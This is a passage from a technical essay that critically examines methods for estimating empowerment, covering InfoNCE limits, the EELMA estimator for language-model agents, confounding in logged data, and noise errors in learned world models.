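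The sum has too many terms to compute for long sequences, so another network learns to approximate the formula's value. Mohamed and Rezende report that network's output as the empowerment. This fitted value can fall above or below the bound, so the inequality no longer guarantees that it is at most the true empowerment.

They compared their estimates with exact values from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in small grid worlds of up to 400 states. The agent had five actions and a horizon of five steps, and the network's only input was images of 20 × 20 pixels. In a world with two rooms, the best-fitting line between true and estimated empowerment had a slope of 1 and lay 0.12 bits too low, with an R² of 0.90. This is good evidence that the method can rank locations by empowerment, but it is a weak test for inflation, because true empowerment ran from about 2 to 4 bits and nothing in these rooms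 moved except the agent. They did not test a place where the agent had no influence, or one with a random screen.

### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE turns estimation into a multiple-choice test. The network sees an action, its true outcome and K − 1 outcomes from other moments in the log, and gives each outcome a positive score r. The estimate is

average of log₂ [ r(a, s′₁) / ((1/K) Σ r(a, s′ⱼ)) ],

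where s′₁ is the true outcome and the sum covers all K. The denominator includes the true outcome's own score, so the ratio cannot exceed K even if every wrong outcome scores almost 0. The estimate is therefore at most log₂ K, or 8 bits for a batch of 256. Abdelaleem and colleagues used batches of 128 and saw the estimates level off at about 7 bits as they raised the true value further.

On fresh, independent data, the average InfoNCE value also never exceeds the true mutual information. On training data it can, for the same reason that the decoder's estimate can. With 40 dead presses and a batch of 40, a network that has memorised which ten numbers followed each button gives an estimate of 2 bits. If the actions are texts that never repeat, the network can memorise every pair, and the estimate rises to log₂ K. InfoNCE cannot go above this ceiling, but with K = 256 the ceiling is 8 bits,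 which is a large error for an agent whose true influence is a fraction of a bit.

InfoNCE can also underestimate mutual information that is well below its ceiling. With four live buttons and a batch of four, some of the wrong outcomes show the same open door as the true one, and the best possible network scores 1.32 bits instead of 2. A batch of 64 gives 1.97 bits and a batch of 256 gives 1.99. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that InfoNCE should not count as an estimator of mutual information, because it measures a different quantity and cannot match the true value with any finite batch. The button example supports this conclusion but contradicts the paper's formula for a tighter ceiling. When the true value is 2 bits, the formula would limit the estimate to 1.19 bits for a batch of four and 1.93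 for a batch of 64, but the scores in the button example exceed both limits.

More importantly for inflation, they point out that multiplying all the scores for one action by ten leaves the fraction in the formula unchanged, so training cannot determine the scores' overall scale. At best, the network learns the true probability ratio multiplied by an arbitrary factor that may differ between actions. The factor cancels in the InfoNCE value, but it makes the scores unsuitable as estimates of the ratio.

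### What a sample of N can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a procedure turns N independent samples into a number B and, whatever the distribution behind the samples, B is no greater than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Such a procedure is a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound. The theorem states that for N of at least 50, and for any distribution, B will be at most

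2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. A nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. The limit is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

The proof relies on worlds that look the same in a small sample. A sample of N outcomes from a set much larger than N² will rarely contain a repeat. A log with no repeats could therefore come from a world with a modest multiple of N² possible outcomes or from one with vastly more. A valid lower bound on entropy has to hold in both cases, so it cannot exceed the entropy of the smaller world, which is about log N² plus a constant. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy and has the same limit.

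Guaranteeing a lower bound of 100 bits without assumptions about the underlying distribution would take about 90 trillion samples. The theorem also contradicts a published result that MINE can reach any accuracy with a moderate number of samples, and McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof. They don't claim that large estimates must be wrong. Their proposed estimator subtracts one estimated entropy from another, and it is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

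The theorem doesn't help to detect small errors, such as 2 bits memorised from 1,000 presses that did nothing, because they fall far below the 27-bit limit. A large estimate can also be legitimate if the experimenter knows the action probabilities, because the method is then no longer distribution-free. Suppose 100 two-way switches are each wired to their own lamp, and the experimenter sets them at random in each trial. Averaging a decoder's probabilities with those of a uniform guess keeps every score between −1 and 99 bits. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such scores is likely to be from its true mean, and with 1,000 fresh trials it guarantees at least 94 bits with 99% confidence. This method is mostly unavailable for a language-model agent that chooses its own text, because its probabilities over all possible actions are hard to compute.

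### How EELMA works

EELMA, the method of Song and colleagues for language-model agents, avoids action probabilities by comparing two predictions of the future, one that uses the action and one that doesn't. It works as follows:

1. The program takes an observation o and the action a that followed it from a recorded session, and then a later observation o_* at a random delay.
2. A pretrained language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and a small trainable network compresses this to 32 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together.
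3. Further networks calculate two scores for each later observation. One score is based on o and a together, and the other on o alone. Each score is a dot product, which multiplies two lists of 32 numbers item by item and adds up the results.
4. Training improves both scores with InfoNCE in batches of 256, where the wrong answers are later observations from other sessions.
5. The estimate is the score with the action minus the score without it, averaged over the samples.

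The subtraction works because of what each score should approximate after training, up to a leftover term:

score with action ≈ log [ P(o_* | o, a) / P(o_*) ] + C₁(o, a)

score without action ≈ log [ P(o_* | o) / P(o_*) ] + C₂(o)

P(o_*) cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the log ratio in the definition of effective empowerment, plus C₁ − C₂. With live buttons and no screen, the score with the action is log₂ (1/0.25) = 2 bits and the score without it is 0, so the difference is 2 bits. With dead buttons, both scores should be the same. The estimate uses the scores and not the InfoNCE values, so the 8-bit ceiling does not apply.

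The ceiling can still affect training. Suppose the current page narrows the next page down to one in 1,024 possibilities, and the action narrows it further to one in 4,096, so the agent has 2 bits of influence. In a batch of 256, the wrong answers rarely resemble the right one, and the best possible InfoNCE values are 7.76 bits without the action and 7.94 with it. The 2 bits of influence change the training objective by only 0.18 bits, so training only weakly rewards the network for learning it. An estimate could then miss much of the influence.

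The training formula in the paper's appendix divides each score by a temperature, a trainable number that starts at 1 and falls during training, but the formula for the final estimate doesn't show this division. If the final temperature were 0.5, leaving out the division would halve the estimate.

### Why the difference is not a lower bound

Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound. Suppose a room has dead buttons and a screen that shows one of eight pictures, which stays the same when the agent presses. The current picture reveals 3 bits about the next one, and the button adds nothing, so the true values with and without the action are both 3 bits. Suppose also that both sets of scores are at the correct level, with no leftover terms. If the scores with the action average 2.8 bits and those without it average 2.3, both averages are valid lower bounds. The estimate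 is 2.8 − 2.3 = 0.5 bits, although the agent has no influence. In general,

estimate = true value + shortfall without the action − shortfall with the action,

which in this case is 0 + 0.7 − 0.2.

The network that sees the action could have the smaller shortfall because a long page loses detail when the program compresses it to 32 numbers, and agents often repeat details from the page in their actions. If the agent writes "press the button under the sailing boat", the network may be able to identify the picture from the action text even if the compression lost it. The picture will still be on the next screen, so the prediction improves and EELMA counts the improvement as influence. If the action text makes training harder, the network that sees it can have the larger shortfall, and the estimate is then negative.

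Subtracting the two scores doesn't cancel out memorisation either. With 40 dead presses from the same starting screen, the score without the action stays at 0 because nothing in its input distinguishes one press from another. The score with the action can reach 2 bits because the network can memorise which numbers followed which button. The published training procedure doesn't set sessions aside for scoring. In the text-game tests, 10,000 training steps with batches of 256 draw 2.56 million examples from 800 sessions, so each session is used at least 3,200 times.

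The leftover terms can inflate the estimate even if both networks fit perfectly. Raising every score with the action by 0.5 bits changes none of the multiple-choice results, so training does not correct it, but the estimate rises by 0.5 bits. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is accurate only if C₁ − C₂ averages about 0, and that neither a finite batch nor imperfect training guarantees this. They also say that both terms vanish at the best solution as K grows without limit. This conflicts with the proof by Ryu and colleagues that, for every batch of two or more, the best InfoNCE solution leaves the factor undetermined. Raising the scores for one action does not change the fraction, whether there are 256 candidates or a million. A larger batch therefore does not solve the problem, though training may happen to keep the terms small.

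Ryu and colleagues propose a fix called InfoNCE-anchor, which adds "none of the K outcomes is the true one" as a possible answer to the multiple-choice test. The network judges how likely this answer is by comparing the scores with a fixed number, so raising all the scores together now changes the loss. At the best solution, the score equals the probability ratio itself. In their experiments, the method gave much less biased estimates of mutual information. Using it for both of EELMA's scores should remove C₁ and C₂ in principle, but it would not prevent memorisation or unequal shortfalls.

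### How closely EELMA matches direct counts

Mutual information can't be negative, and neither can its value for a single action in a given state. Yet EELMA gave an average of −0.094 bits when an agent typed invalid login details on a website. Song and colleagues attribute such values to the limited sample and to approximation errors. Each value is the difference of two scores, which is not a lower bound, although they describe it as one that happens to lie below zero. The negative average shows that errors of about a tenth of a bit occur. An upward error of the same size would be harder to notice, because a small positive value looks plausible.

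The main evidence for EELMA's accuracy comes from comparisons with direct counting in Gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi. Across individual states, the rank correlations between the two methods were between 0.80 and 0.94, which is strong evidence that EELMA can tell states with more influence from states with less, at least in small games. But rank correlation ignores the size of the estimates, so it would be just as high if EELMA added 0.5 bits to every state. The typical errors do reflect size, and on the original text they were 42% of the average empowerment in Gridworld and 54% in the Tower of Hanoi. EELMA's average was 11% too high in Gridworld and 24% too low in the Tower of Hanoi, so it doesn't err consistently in one direction.

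Direct counting overestimates when there are too few recorded sessions, and a network that memorises the same sessions would tend towards the same inflated value. Agreement between the two methods therefore cannot rule out a shared error. Song and colleagues found that estimates stabilise with about half of the data, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because direct counting on very short logs can also give estimates that barely change when the sample doubles.

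The choice of language model and the way it is trained affect accuracy too. The researchers compared three pretrained text encoders on the rewritten Gridworld text. The typical error ranged from 0.034 bits for the smallest encoder, MiniLM-L6-v2, to 0.054 bits for E5-Small-v2. They then tested four ways of training E5-Small-v2:

| Training of the text encoder | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None, encoder frozen | 0.107 bits |
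| LoRA, a small set of added parameters | 0.056 bits |
| Last two layers | Training collapsed |
| All layers | Training collapsed |

Song and colleagues suggest that the collapses occurred because InfoNCE is sensitive to the make-up of each batch when the encoder changes quickly, and that other settings might prevent them. They recommend LoRA. In a game, a comparison with direct counts shows which version is best. Real websites have no such benchmark, and the researchers used a different, much larger encoder for them. Three training runs on the same web data gave standard deviations of up to 0.06 bits. These measure variation between runs, but not any error that all the runs share.

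The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimate empowerment from a definition and a summary of the transitions in each state. Its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. They interpret this as a failure to calculate, with the model confusing varied outcomes with control. But they requested a score from 0 to 10, while the true averages were between 0.1 and 0.3 bits, so much of the gap may come from the scale. The test shows that such scores are not bits, but not how well the model can judge influence.

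### A learned Gaussian channel

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, avoid variational bounds altogether. Their method, Latent-GCE, trains networks to represent observations and action sequences as lists of numbers, so that the later state is approximately a matrix G(s) times the actions, plus Gaussian noise. The capacity of such a channel has a known formula:

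E(s) = max ½ Σ log₂ (1 + σᵢpᵢ).

Each σᵢ measures how strongly one combination of actions affects the outcome, and pᵢ is the share of a fixed total power that the agent spends on it. The best shares are simple to calculate.

Zhao and colleagues describe the result as an unbiased estimator of empowerment, meaning that its errors average to 0. This can't be true in general, because the formula, like the plug-in estimator, can only err upwards for an agent with no influence. Here, chance patterns in the noise make the fitted matrix slightly different from 0, which inflates the estimate. The inflation shrinks as the data grow, but only if the Gaussian model is correct.

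The value in bits also depends on an arbitrary scale. The formula assumes a fixed noise level, and training does not measure the actual level. If the network represents the same outcomes with numbers twice as large, G(s) doubles and the estimated capacity rises, although the environment has not changed.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with variational methods in simulated physical systems. All the methods they trained kept a ball near the centre of a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum upright. Across ten training runs, its estimates also varied less relative to their average. Because the methods produced values on different scales, the researchers normalised the maps of empowerment before comparing them. The results are evidence that Latent-GCE finds the states with the most empowerment, which is all an agent needs to choose between them, but they don't show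 that its estimates in bits are correct.

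## Correlation and luck mistaken for influence

A log of an agent's behaviour records which actions it took and what happened next. An estimator can recover at most the mutual information between the logged actions and outcomes under the agent's own choices, which can be positive even if the actions had no effect. More data and a better network only bring the estimate closer to that value.

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use scurvy among sailors to explain the problem. P(health | fruit) describes the health of sailors who happened to eat fruit, while P(health | do(fruit)) describes how healthy the crew would be if everyone had to eat fruit. Empowerment requires the second, called the interventional distribution. The two can differ when a confounder, a hidden factor, affects both the action and the outcome. In medicine, for example, a patient's social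 and economic position can affect both treatment and recovery, so comparing treated and untreated patients can make the treatment look better or worse than it is.

Confounding can hide influence as well as inflate it. If an agent turns on a heater whenever the weather is cold to keep a room at exactly 20 degrees, the logged temperature is the same whatever the agent did. The mutual information between the agent's actions and the temperature is 0, although the heater controls the temperature.

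### An agent that seems to choose its bear

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates confounding with a small decision problem called FuzzyBear. An agent in a forest sees either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability, and then either hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy bear earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. A sensible agent hugs teddy bears and runs from grizzlies.

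Suppose chance picks a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability before each visit, and the agent sees which it is, then hugs every teddy bear and escapes from every grizzly. An analyst has a log of many visits that lists the action and the kind of bear but omits what the agent saw before acting, so the analyst treats every visit as starting from the same state. The kind of bear has an entropy of 1 bit, and the action removes all uncertainty about it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Running the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the same data also gives 1 bit. But the agent's influence over the kind of bear is 0, because the bear was picked before the agent acted.

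The agent does control whether a hug happens, so 1 bit would be correct if the outcome were "hug or no hug".

Rezende and colleagues measure the error in rewards instead of bits. They consider a model that predicts the reward from the starting state and the planned actions, without the bear. They call this a partial model because it leaves out some of what the agent observes. The true average reward for visiting the forest and hugging whatever is there is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. A model that learns from a sensible agent's log will predict a reward close to 1, because nearly all the hugs in the log involved teddy bears. What it learns is

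P(reward | hug) = Σ P(bear | hug) × P(reward | bear, hug),

whereas planning needs

P(reward | do(hug)) = Σ P(bear) × P(reward | bear, hug).

Unlike P(bear), P(bear | hug) depends on the agent's policy. The table shows how both errors grow as the agent gets better at telling the bears apart. In each row, the agent is equally likely to make the sensible choice with either bear.

| Chance of the sensible choice | Predicted reward for a hug | Information between action and bear |
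|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 | 1 bit |
| True value in every case | 0.25 | 0 bits |

A more capable agent seems to have more control over the bears, although it only perceives them better. Rezende and colleagues note that the problem extends beyond toy examples, since a model could learn from medical records that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

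The error also leads to bad plans. In a variant called AvoidFuzzyBear, the agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Going to the forest is worth at most 0.5, even to an agent that always reacts correctly, but a planner that expects a reward of nearly 1 from a hug will choose the forest.

### Correcting for what the agent knew

An agent that chose its action without looking at the bear would produce an unconfounded log. Rezende and colleagues reject this as a general solution, because in a complex environment such an agent would need an enormous amount of data before it reached any interesting states. They use a backdoor variable instead, which is a recorded quantity z that carries everything the agent knows on its way to the action. With z in the log, one can compute the interventional distribution from ordinary data:

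P(outcome | do(action)) = Σ P(z) × P(outcome | z, action).

Researchers can usually find such a variable because they built the agent and can inspect its computations. One candidate is the agent's whole internal state, which is informative but hard to model. Smaller candidates are the probabilities the policy gives to each action and the action the agent intended before any random exploration.

For example, suppose the sensible agent follows its intention 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two actions at random, so it does the opposite of what it intended in 5% of encounters. In the raw log, 95% of hugged bears are teddies, which gives a predicted reward of 0.93 for a hug and 0.71 bits of information between action and bear. Splitting the log by intention shows that the bear was always a teddy when the agent intended to hug and always a grizzly when it intended to run, whatever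 the agent then did. Each intention occurs half the time, so P(teddy | do(hug)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The probability is the same for do(run), so the estimated influence over the bear falls to 0. The predicted reward for a hug falls to the correct 0.25.

The correction depends on the agent's mistakes. In 1,000 encounters, the agent would hug a grizzly by mistake about 25 times, and those hugs are the only evidence of what hugging a grizzly leads to. If the agent always did what it intended, the log would contain no such hugs, and the formula would lack a value it needs.

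Rezende and colleagues tested the correction in several ways:

- **FuzzyBear.** They generated 500 random policies and calculated exactly what each kind of model would learn from them, so sampling error played no part. The better the policy, the more unrealistically optimistic the uncorrected model became. The agent could always achieve the value that the corrected model predicted.
- **AvoidFuzzyBear.** With trained models and a search over possible plans, only the uncorrected model failed, because it kept choosing the forest.
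- **MiniPacman.** In this simplified version of the arcade game, all the models learned from the same pretrained policy, and the uncorrected model led to visibly lower rewards.
- **A simulated 3D maze.** Food appeared at random on the left or the right of a T-junction, and an agent learned to collect it. When the corrected model generated its own imagined walks, about half of them ended with food, which matches the random placement. The uncorrected model produced food too often, as if turning towards a side caused the food to be there.

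The maze result comes closest to an inflated empowerment estimate, although the researchers did not measure any of these effects in bits. They also note that the correction protects a model only against changes in the agent's policy, not against other changes in the environment.

### A note that predicts where the agent goes

Language-model agents usually act on instructions, which can create a correlation between an action and an outcome the action did not cause. Suppose an experimenter gives an agent one of four rooms as its goal, chosen at random. The agent writes a note, such as "Plan: go to the kitchen", and then walks to that room. The goal stays in the agent's prompt throughout, and the agent never reads the note. Across many sessions the note always matches the final room, so the mutual information between them is 2 bits, even though deleting or changing the note would not affect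 where the agent goes.

If the agent had a short memory and relied on the note to remember its goal, changing the note would send it to a different room, and the 2 bits would measure real influence. Both agents could leave identical logs, so no analysis of notes and rooms alone can distinguish them.

Including the goal in the description of the state removes the false credit for the note, but it also removes the credit for the agent's choice of door. Once the goal is known, neither helps predict the final room, because this agent always goes to the room its goal specifies. The table assumes that the note has no effect and that the agent later chooses freely among four doors.

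| | Note | Choice of door |
|---|---|---|
| True empowerment over the final room | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Estimate from the log, goal left out of the state | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Estimate from the log, goal included in the state | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Neither estimate is right for both actions. The estimate for the choice of door is 0 bits because the agent had a settled purpose, even though it could have chosen any of three other doors.

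The agent's full prompt would be a valid backdoor variable, because it contains everything the model receives before it writes. Once the prompt is fixed, only the random choice of words varies. But long prompts rarely recur, and an agent whose goal is the kitchen may never write "bathroom" in its note. The log then lacks the data needed for comparison, like a log without accidental hugs, and getting that data requires new runs with randomised actions.

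### Whether EELMA's observations contain the goal

The effect on EELMA depends on what its networks read. Song and colleagues publish the templates for the text that each agent received:

| Environment | Text given at each step | Where the goal appears |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Locations of the agent and the boxes | Only in the opening instructions |
| Tower of Hanoi | Current configuration and goal configuration | In every observation |
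| WebArena, a benchmark with copies of real websites | Page content, address, objective and previous action | In every observation |

The paper also states that the estimator uses only observations and actions and "never references task goals or rewards". The goals serve to make the agents behave in varied ways. The Gridworld template is consistent with this claim. For the claim to hold in the other two environments, the program would have to remove the goal before the networks read the text, but the description of the method doesn't mention such a step. The goal seems to have been absent from the Tower of Hanoi text, since the published examples of rewritten observations mention only rods and disks, and the benchmark values depend on the configuration of the disks regardless of the goal. It is unclear whether the networks saw the goal in WebArena.

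If the observations omit the goal, EELMA can credit actions with effects that come from the goal. For example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal five cells to its left or right, and each observation gives only its position. It walks straight to the goal and stays there. Its first step shows which side the goal is on, so in the log that step carries 1 bit of information about every later position. But if the agent were forced to step the wrong way first, it would turn round and arrive two steps late. Its position from the seventh step onwards would be the same either way, so the first step has no influence on it. With γ = 0.9, delays of seven steps or more make up 48% of the weight in effective empowerment.

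This could affect some comparisons between agents. For example, step-by-step reasoning raises estimated empowerment in Gridworld, but some of that gain may arise because the agents' moves reveal more about their goals. Song and colleagues don't specify whether the action text that EELMA reads includes the agent's reasoning. If it does, the reasoning may state the goal, like the note about the kitchen.

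If WebArena's objective remains in the text, it creates the opposite problem. The same objective appears in both the current page and the later one, so the network can match the pages by objective alone. In a domain with 182 different tasks, this can contribute up to 7.5 bits to the estimate. That leaves little room under InfoNCE's 8-bit ceiling, so the estimate can miss much of the agent's influence.

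The theory behind the method also relies on the link through the goal. Song and colleagues adapt a proof that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on an agent's average reward over many goals. The proof considers values of γ close to 1, where the later state is typically very far in the future. It assumes that the agent can reach every state, and that the effect of the starting point and the early actions has worn off by the time of the later state. In that limit, the actions and the later state are connected only through the reward the agent is pursuing, so the mutual information comes entirely from a confounder. This may be a good reason to expect estimates to rise with task performance, as they did in most of the tests, but it is also a reason not to read them as the causal effect of individual actions.

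### Why a second estimate from the same log agrees

Every session with "kitchen" in the idle note ended in the kitchen, so direct counting gives a probability of 1 and an estimate of 2 bits. A perfect neural estimator would also give 2 bits, because both methods estimate the same quantity from the same choices. The close agreement that Song and colleagues found between EELMA and direct counting is therefore not evidence against confounding.

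Other checks on sampling error fail for the same reason. The association between note and room is real, so it persists in fresh sessions and in a log a hundred times as long. Shuffling the notes across sessions would bring the estimate down to about 0, which would make the original 2 bits look significant. Rezende and colleagues point out that, in general, neither more data nor a better model can recover the interventional distribution from a confounded log without extra assumptions.

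The calculation of maximum empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi is different because a program generated possible futures by making moves itself, so an agent's goal could not affect which moves were made. Effective empowerment above this maximum would be a warning of confounding. The measured value was lower, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out that part of it was confounded, because the agents may have used much less than the maximum. The comparison is also imperfect because the program, unlike the agents, did not pursue a goal after its first move.

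### How luck can count as skill

Randomly chosen actions remove confounding, but an estimate can still count chance events as part of what the agent did, depending on how the method defines an action. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) proposed measuring empowerment over options, which are ways of behaving that last until the agent decides to stop, because fixed action sequences can't respond to chance events.

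Gregor and colleagues show the weakness of fixed action sequences in a simulated grid laid out like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe moves on one colour, and only up and down are safe on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it stays stuck for a long time, and a correct move sometimes fails to move it. An agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on, so its calculated empowerment is very low and decreases as the sequence gets longer. An agent that looks before each move can go anywhere on the grid, and they trained one to do so.

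In the explicit version of the method, the program starts by drawing an option at random from a fixed list. The agent acts according to that option, and a decoder then tries to guess it from the final state. Better guesses earn a higher reward, so the options learn to lead to different places. In a noisy grid world, where a random push followed 20% of the agent's steps, 30 options learned to reach different areas. With 30 options, the score cannot exceed log₂ 30 ≈ 4.91 bits.

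This design avoids both errors in this section. The program draws the option at random, so no hidden factor can influence both the option and the outcome. It also draws the option before any chance event, so the option can't depend on luck. In a room with dead buttons and a screen that shows one of eight pictures at random, knowing the option doesn't help predict the picture, so the true score is 0.

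The randomly assigned room in the note example works like an explicit option. The mutual information between goal and final room is 2 bits, and this is real control because whoever sets the goal determines where the agent ends up. An idle note can never share more information with the final room than this, since it predicts the room only through the goal. Song and colleagues also assigned goals at random in their text games, so they could have measured the information between goals and later states without confounding. But nobody chooses the bear's kind, so an agent can score 1 bit there without controlling it.

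### The whole trajectory as an option

A fixed list of options limits how much empowerment the method can find. Gregor and colleagues therefore also proposed an implicit version, which Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, analyses in detail. Here the option is the whole trajectory, the complete sequence of states and actions until the agent stops. The trajectory contains the final state, so no uncertainty about the final state remains once the trajectory is known. If Ω is the trajectory and s_f the final state,

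I(Ω; s_f) = H(s_f) − H(s_f | Ω) = H(s_f) − 0 = H(s_f).

If an agent's buttons do nothing and it sees one of eight equally likely pictures, the mutual information between its trajectory and the picture is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This is because the trajectory includes the picture and so predicts it perfectly.

Kwon splits the mutual information into two sums over the steps of the trajectory. With h for the history up to that step, a for the action and s′ for the next state, the terms for each step are

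action term = log₂ [ p(a | h, s_f) / p(a | h) ]

transition term = log₂ [ p(s′ | h, a, s_f) / p(s′ | h, a) ].

The action term measures how much more likely the agent's action becomes when one knows how the session ended. The transition term measures the same for the world's response. In a deterministic world, each action has only one possible result, so that result has probability 1 whether or not one knows the ending, and the transition term is 0.

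The original reward for the implicit version uses only the action terms. For dead buttons, knowing the picture doesn't change the probability that the agent pressed any particular button, so the action term is 0. The picture has a probability of 1/8 without knowledge of the ending and 1 with it, so the transition term is 3 bits. The table gives average values for a single action, with all actions equally likely.

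| Situation | Action term | Transition term | Total | True empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four live buttons, no screen | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead buttons, eight random pictures | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Four live buttons, eight random pictures | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Switch that fails one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

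The action term equals the true empowerment in each case, and the transition term is the part of the outcome that chance decided. Over several steps, the action terms also give an agent credit for overcoming bad luck. If a gust of wind blows the agent off course but the agent still always gets where it was heading, the gust has no bearing on where the agent ends up, so its transition term is 0 and the whole score comes from the agent's actions.

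### Kwon's correction

Kwon treats the missing transition term as a bias that keeps the agent from reaching maximal empowerment in a world with chance events, and proposes two ways to restore the term. One trains networks to predict the next state, with and without knowledge of the final state, and requires knowing the number of possible states. The other adds a little random noise to each state and models the result as a mixture of Gaussians, so it doesn't need that number. Kwon notes that neither estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information. Both approach the mutual information only as the learned models approach the true probabilities, and model errors could push the estimates above even the entropy of the final state.

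Kwon compared these two methods with the original in a one-dimensional world, a two-dimensional world and a branching tree. All three methods quickly reached the maximum in the deterministic versions. In the versions with random transitions, the original settled below the maximum, while both of Kwon's methods reached it. In a random grid world with 35 rooms, the original did not reach the distant rooms, but the Gaussian method reached them all.

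These results depend on Kwon's measure of success, the entropy of the final states each agent visited. This equals the mutual information if the option is the whole trajectory, but it counts states reached by chance the same as states reached on purpose. An agent whose buttons did nothing would still score the full 3 bits, whichever one it pressed. The experiments show that the restored term makes agents spread out over more final states in random worlds, but not that it gives them more control over where they end up.

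Spreading out can still be useful. Kwon also ran the 35-room world with external rewards, where entering an ordinary room earned 1 point and entering one special room earned 100. The best strategy was to head for the special room, and to enter the nearest ordinary room if random moves put the special one out of reach. An agent trained with the Gaussian method and the external reward learned this strategy. An agent trained with the original method and one trained on the external reward alone both learned a worse one. This is good evidence that the restored term aids exploration.

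The disagreement is about whether a trajectory counts as an option when chance decides part of it. Gregor and colleagues describe an agent's options as those it knows how to use. An agent whose buttons do nothing can decide to press the third one, but it can't decide to press it and see the seventh picture. The action terms alone are the better measure of an agent's power, while the total is the right measure of how varied its final states are.

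### Planning for a lucky outcome

A similar mistake can occur when a model plans by working backwards from a desired outcome. Sequence models, which learn to continue recorded sessions, can plan this way. The user asks for a session that ends with a high reward, and the model produces the actions that usually preceded high rewards in the log.

Suppose a safe button always gives a reward of 0.6, while a risky button gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The log comes from an agent that pressed both equally often and at random, so there is no confounder. Every session that ended with a reward of 1 involved the risky button. A model that has learned the log perfectly will therefore press the risky button when conditioned on a reward of 1, and will average 0.5 instead of 0.6. If the model also predicts outcomes, it will predict that the risky button gives 1 every time, because it always did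 in the sessions that ended with 1. The true probability is one half, so the prediction contains 1 bit of luck, which equals Kwon's transition term for a winning press.

Randomising the actions doesn't correct this error, because the actions in the log were already random. Asking the model only for outcomes that the agent's choices can bring about avoids it. If the model learns the average reward that follows each button, it will press the safe button, which averages 0.6, rather than the other, which averages 0.5.

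## Errors in learned world models and simulators

An experimenter can also calculate empowerment inside a hand-written simulator or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Both let the experimenter set every action and repeat it as often as necessary, so a short log is no longer a problem. However, a model learned from a confounded log still contains the confounding. The result also describes an agent in the model, so if the model predicts an effect for an action that does nothing in reality, more simulated trials make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

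### A small false effect and too little noise

Take a lever that an agent can push with varying force, and a needle on a dial. A simple model of the two is

needle position = g × force + noise,

where the gain g is the distance the needle moves per unit of force. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², and the average squared force cannot exceed a fixed power P, the capacity of this Gaussian channel is

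E = ½ log₂ (1 + g²P/σ²).

The fraction is the variation the agent can cause divided by the variation it can't control. If the lever does nothing, g is 0 and so is the capacity, however small the noise.

Suppose the lever does nothing, P is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An experimenter who fits a straight line to 100 trials will almost never get a gain of exactly 0. The typical error is 1/√100 = 0.1. The table gives the capacity for a learned gain of 0.1 at different modeled noise levels.

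| Standard deviation of the noise in the model | g²P/σ² | Apparent empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.01 | 0.007 bits |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 bits |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.3 bits |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 6.6 bits |

The error in the gain is the same in every row. With the correct noise, it causes an error of only 0.007 bits, the same as the formula for sampling error gives for 100 trials with two actions and two outcomes. The large errors come from dividing a small false effect by a noise estimate that is too small.

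A model can have too little noise for several reasons. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts a single best guess with no spread, so the experimenter has to supply the noise level, as in the Gaussian-channel estimator of Zhao and colleagues. A network that has memorised its training trials might have errors of about 0.01 on those trials and at least 1 on new ones, so the experimenter should measure the noise on new trials.

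Forecasting several steps ahead can also underestimate noise. Jung and colleagues predicted one step, treated the mean of that prediction as certain, and predicted the next step from it, repeating this so that the final forecast included only the last step's uncertainty. For example, suppose each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1, and the agent's choice of five actions can spread the final state with a variance of 100. The true noise after five steps has a variance of 5, so the capacity is ½ log₂ 21 = 2.2 bits. A forecast that keeps only the last step's noise gives ½ log₂ 101 = 3.3 bits. In a system of this kind, the overestimate over n steps can reach ½ log₂ n, or 3.3 bits for a hundred steps.

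Jung and colleagues note that their method tends to underestimate the variance, and consider the error negligible because they look only three or five steps ahead. That is plausible for the machines they simulated, whose physics is deterministic, but the example shows that five steps can be enough to add a bit to the estimate when noise accumulates.

In their experiments with known physics, they added noise with a variance of 0.01 for a pendulum and 0.001 for a bicycle. Too little noise would give every position of the pendulum a score close to the upper limit for its 125 three-step action sequences, log₂ 125 or about 7 bits, and too much would bring empowerment close to 0. They found suitable values by trial and error, and write that they had no systematic way to choose them. The resulting maps can show which positions give the agent more influence, but the number of bits depends on the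 variance they chose.

### Why maximisation magnifies a model's mistakes

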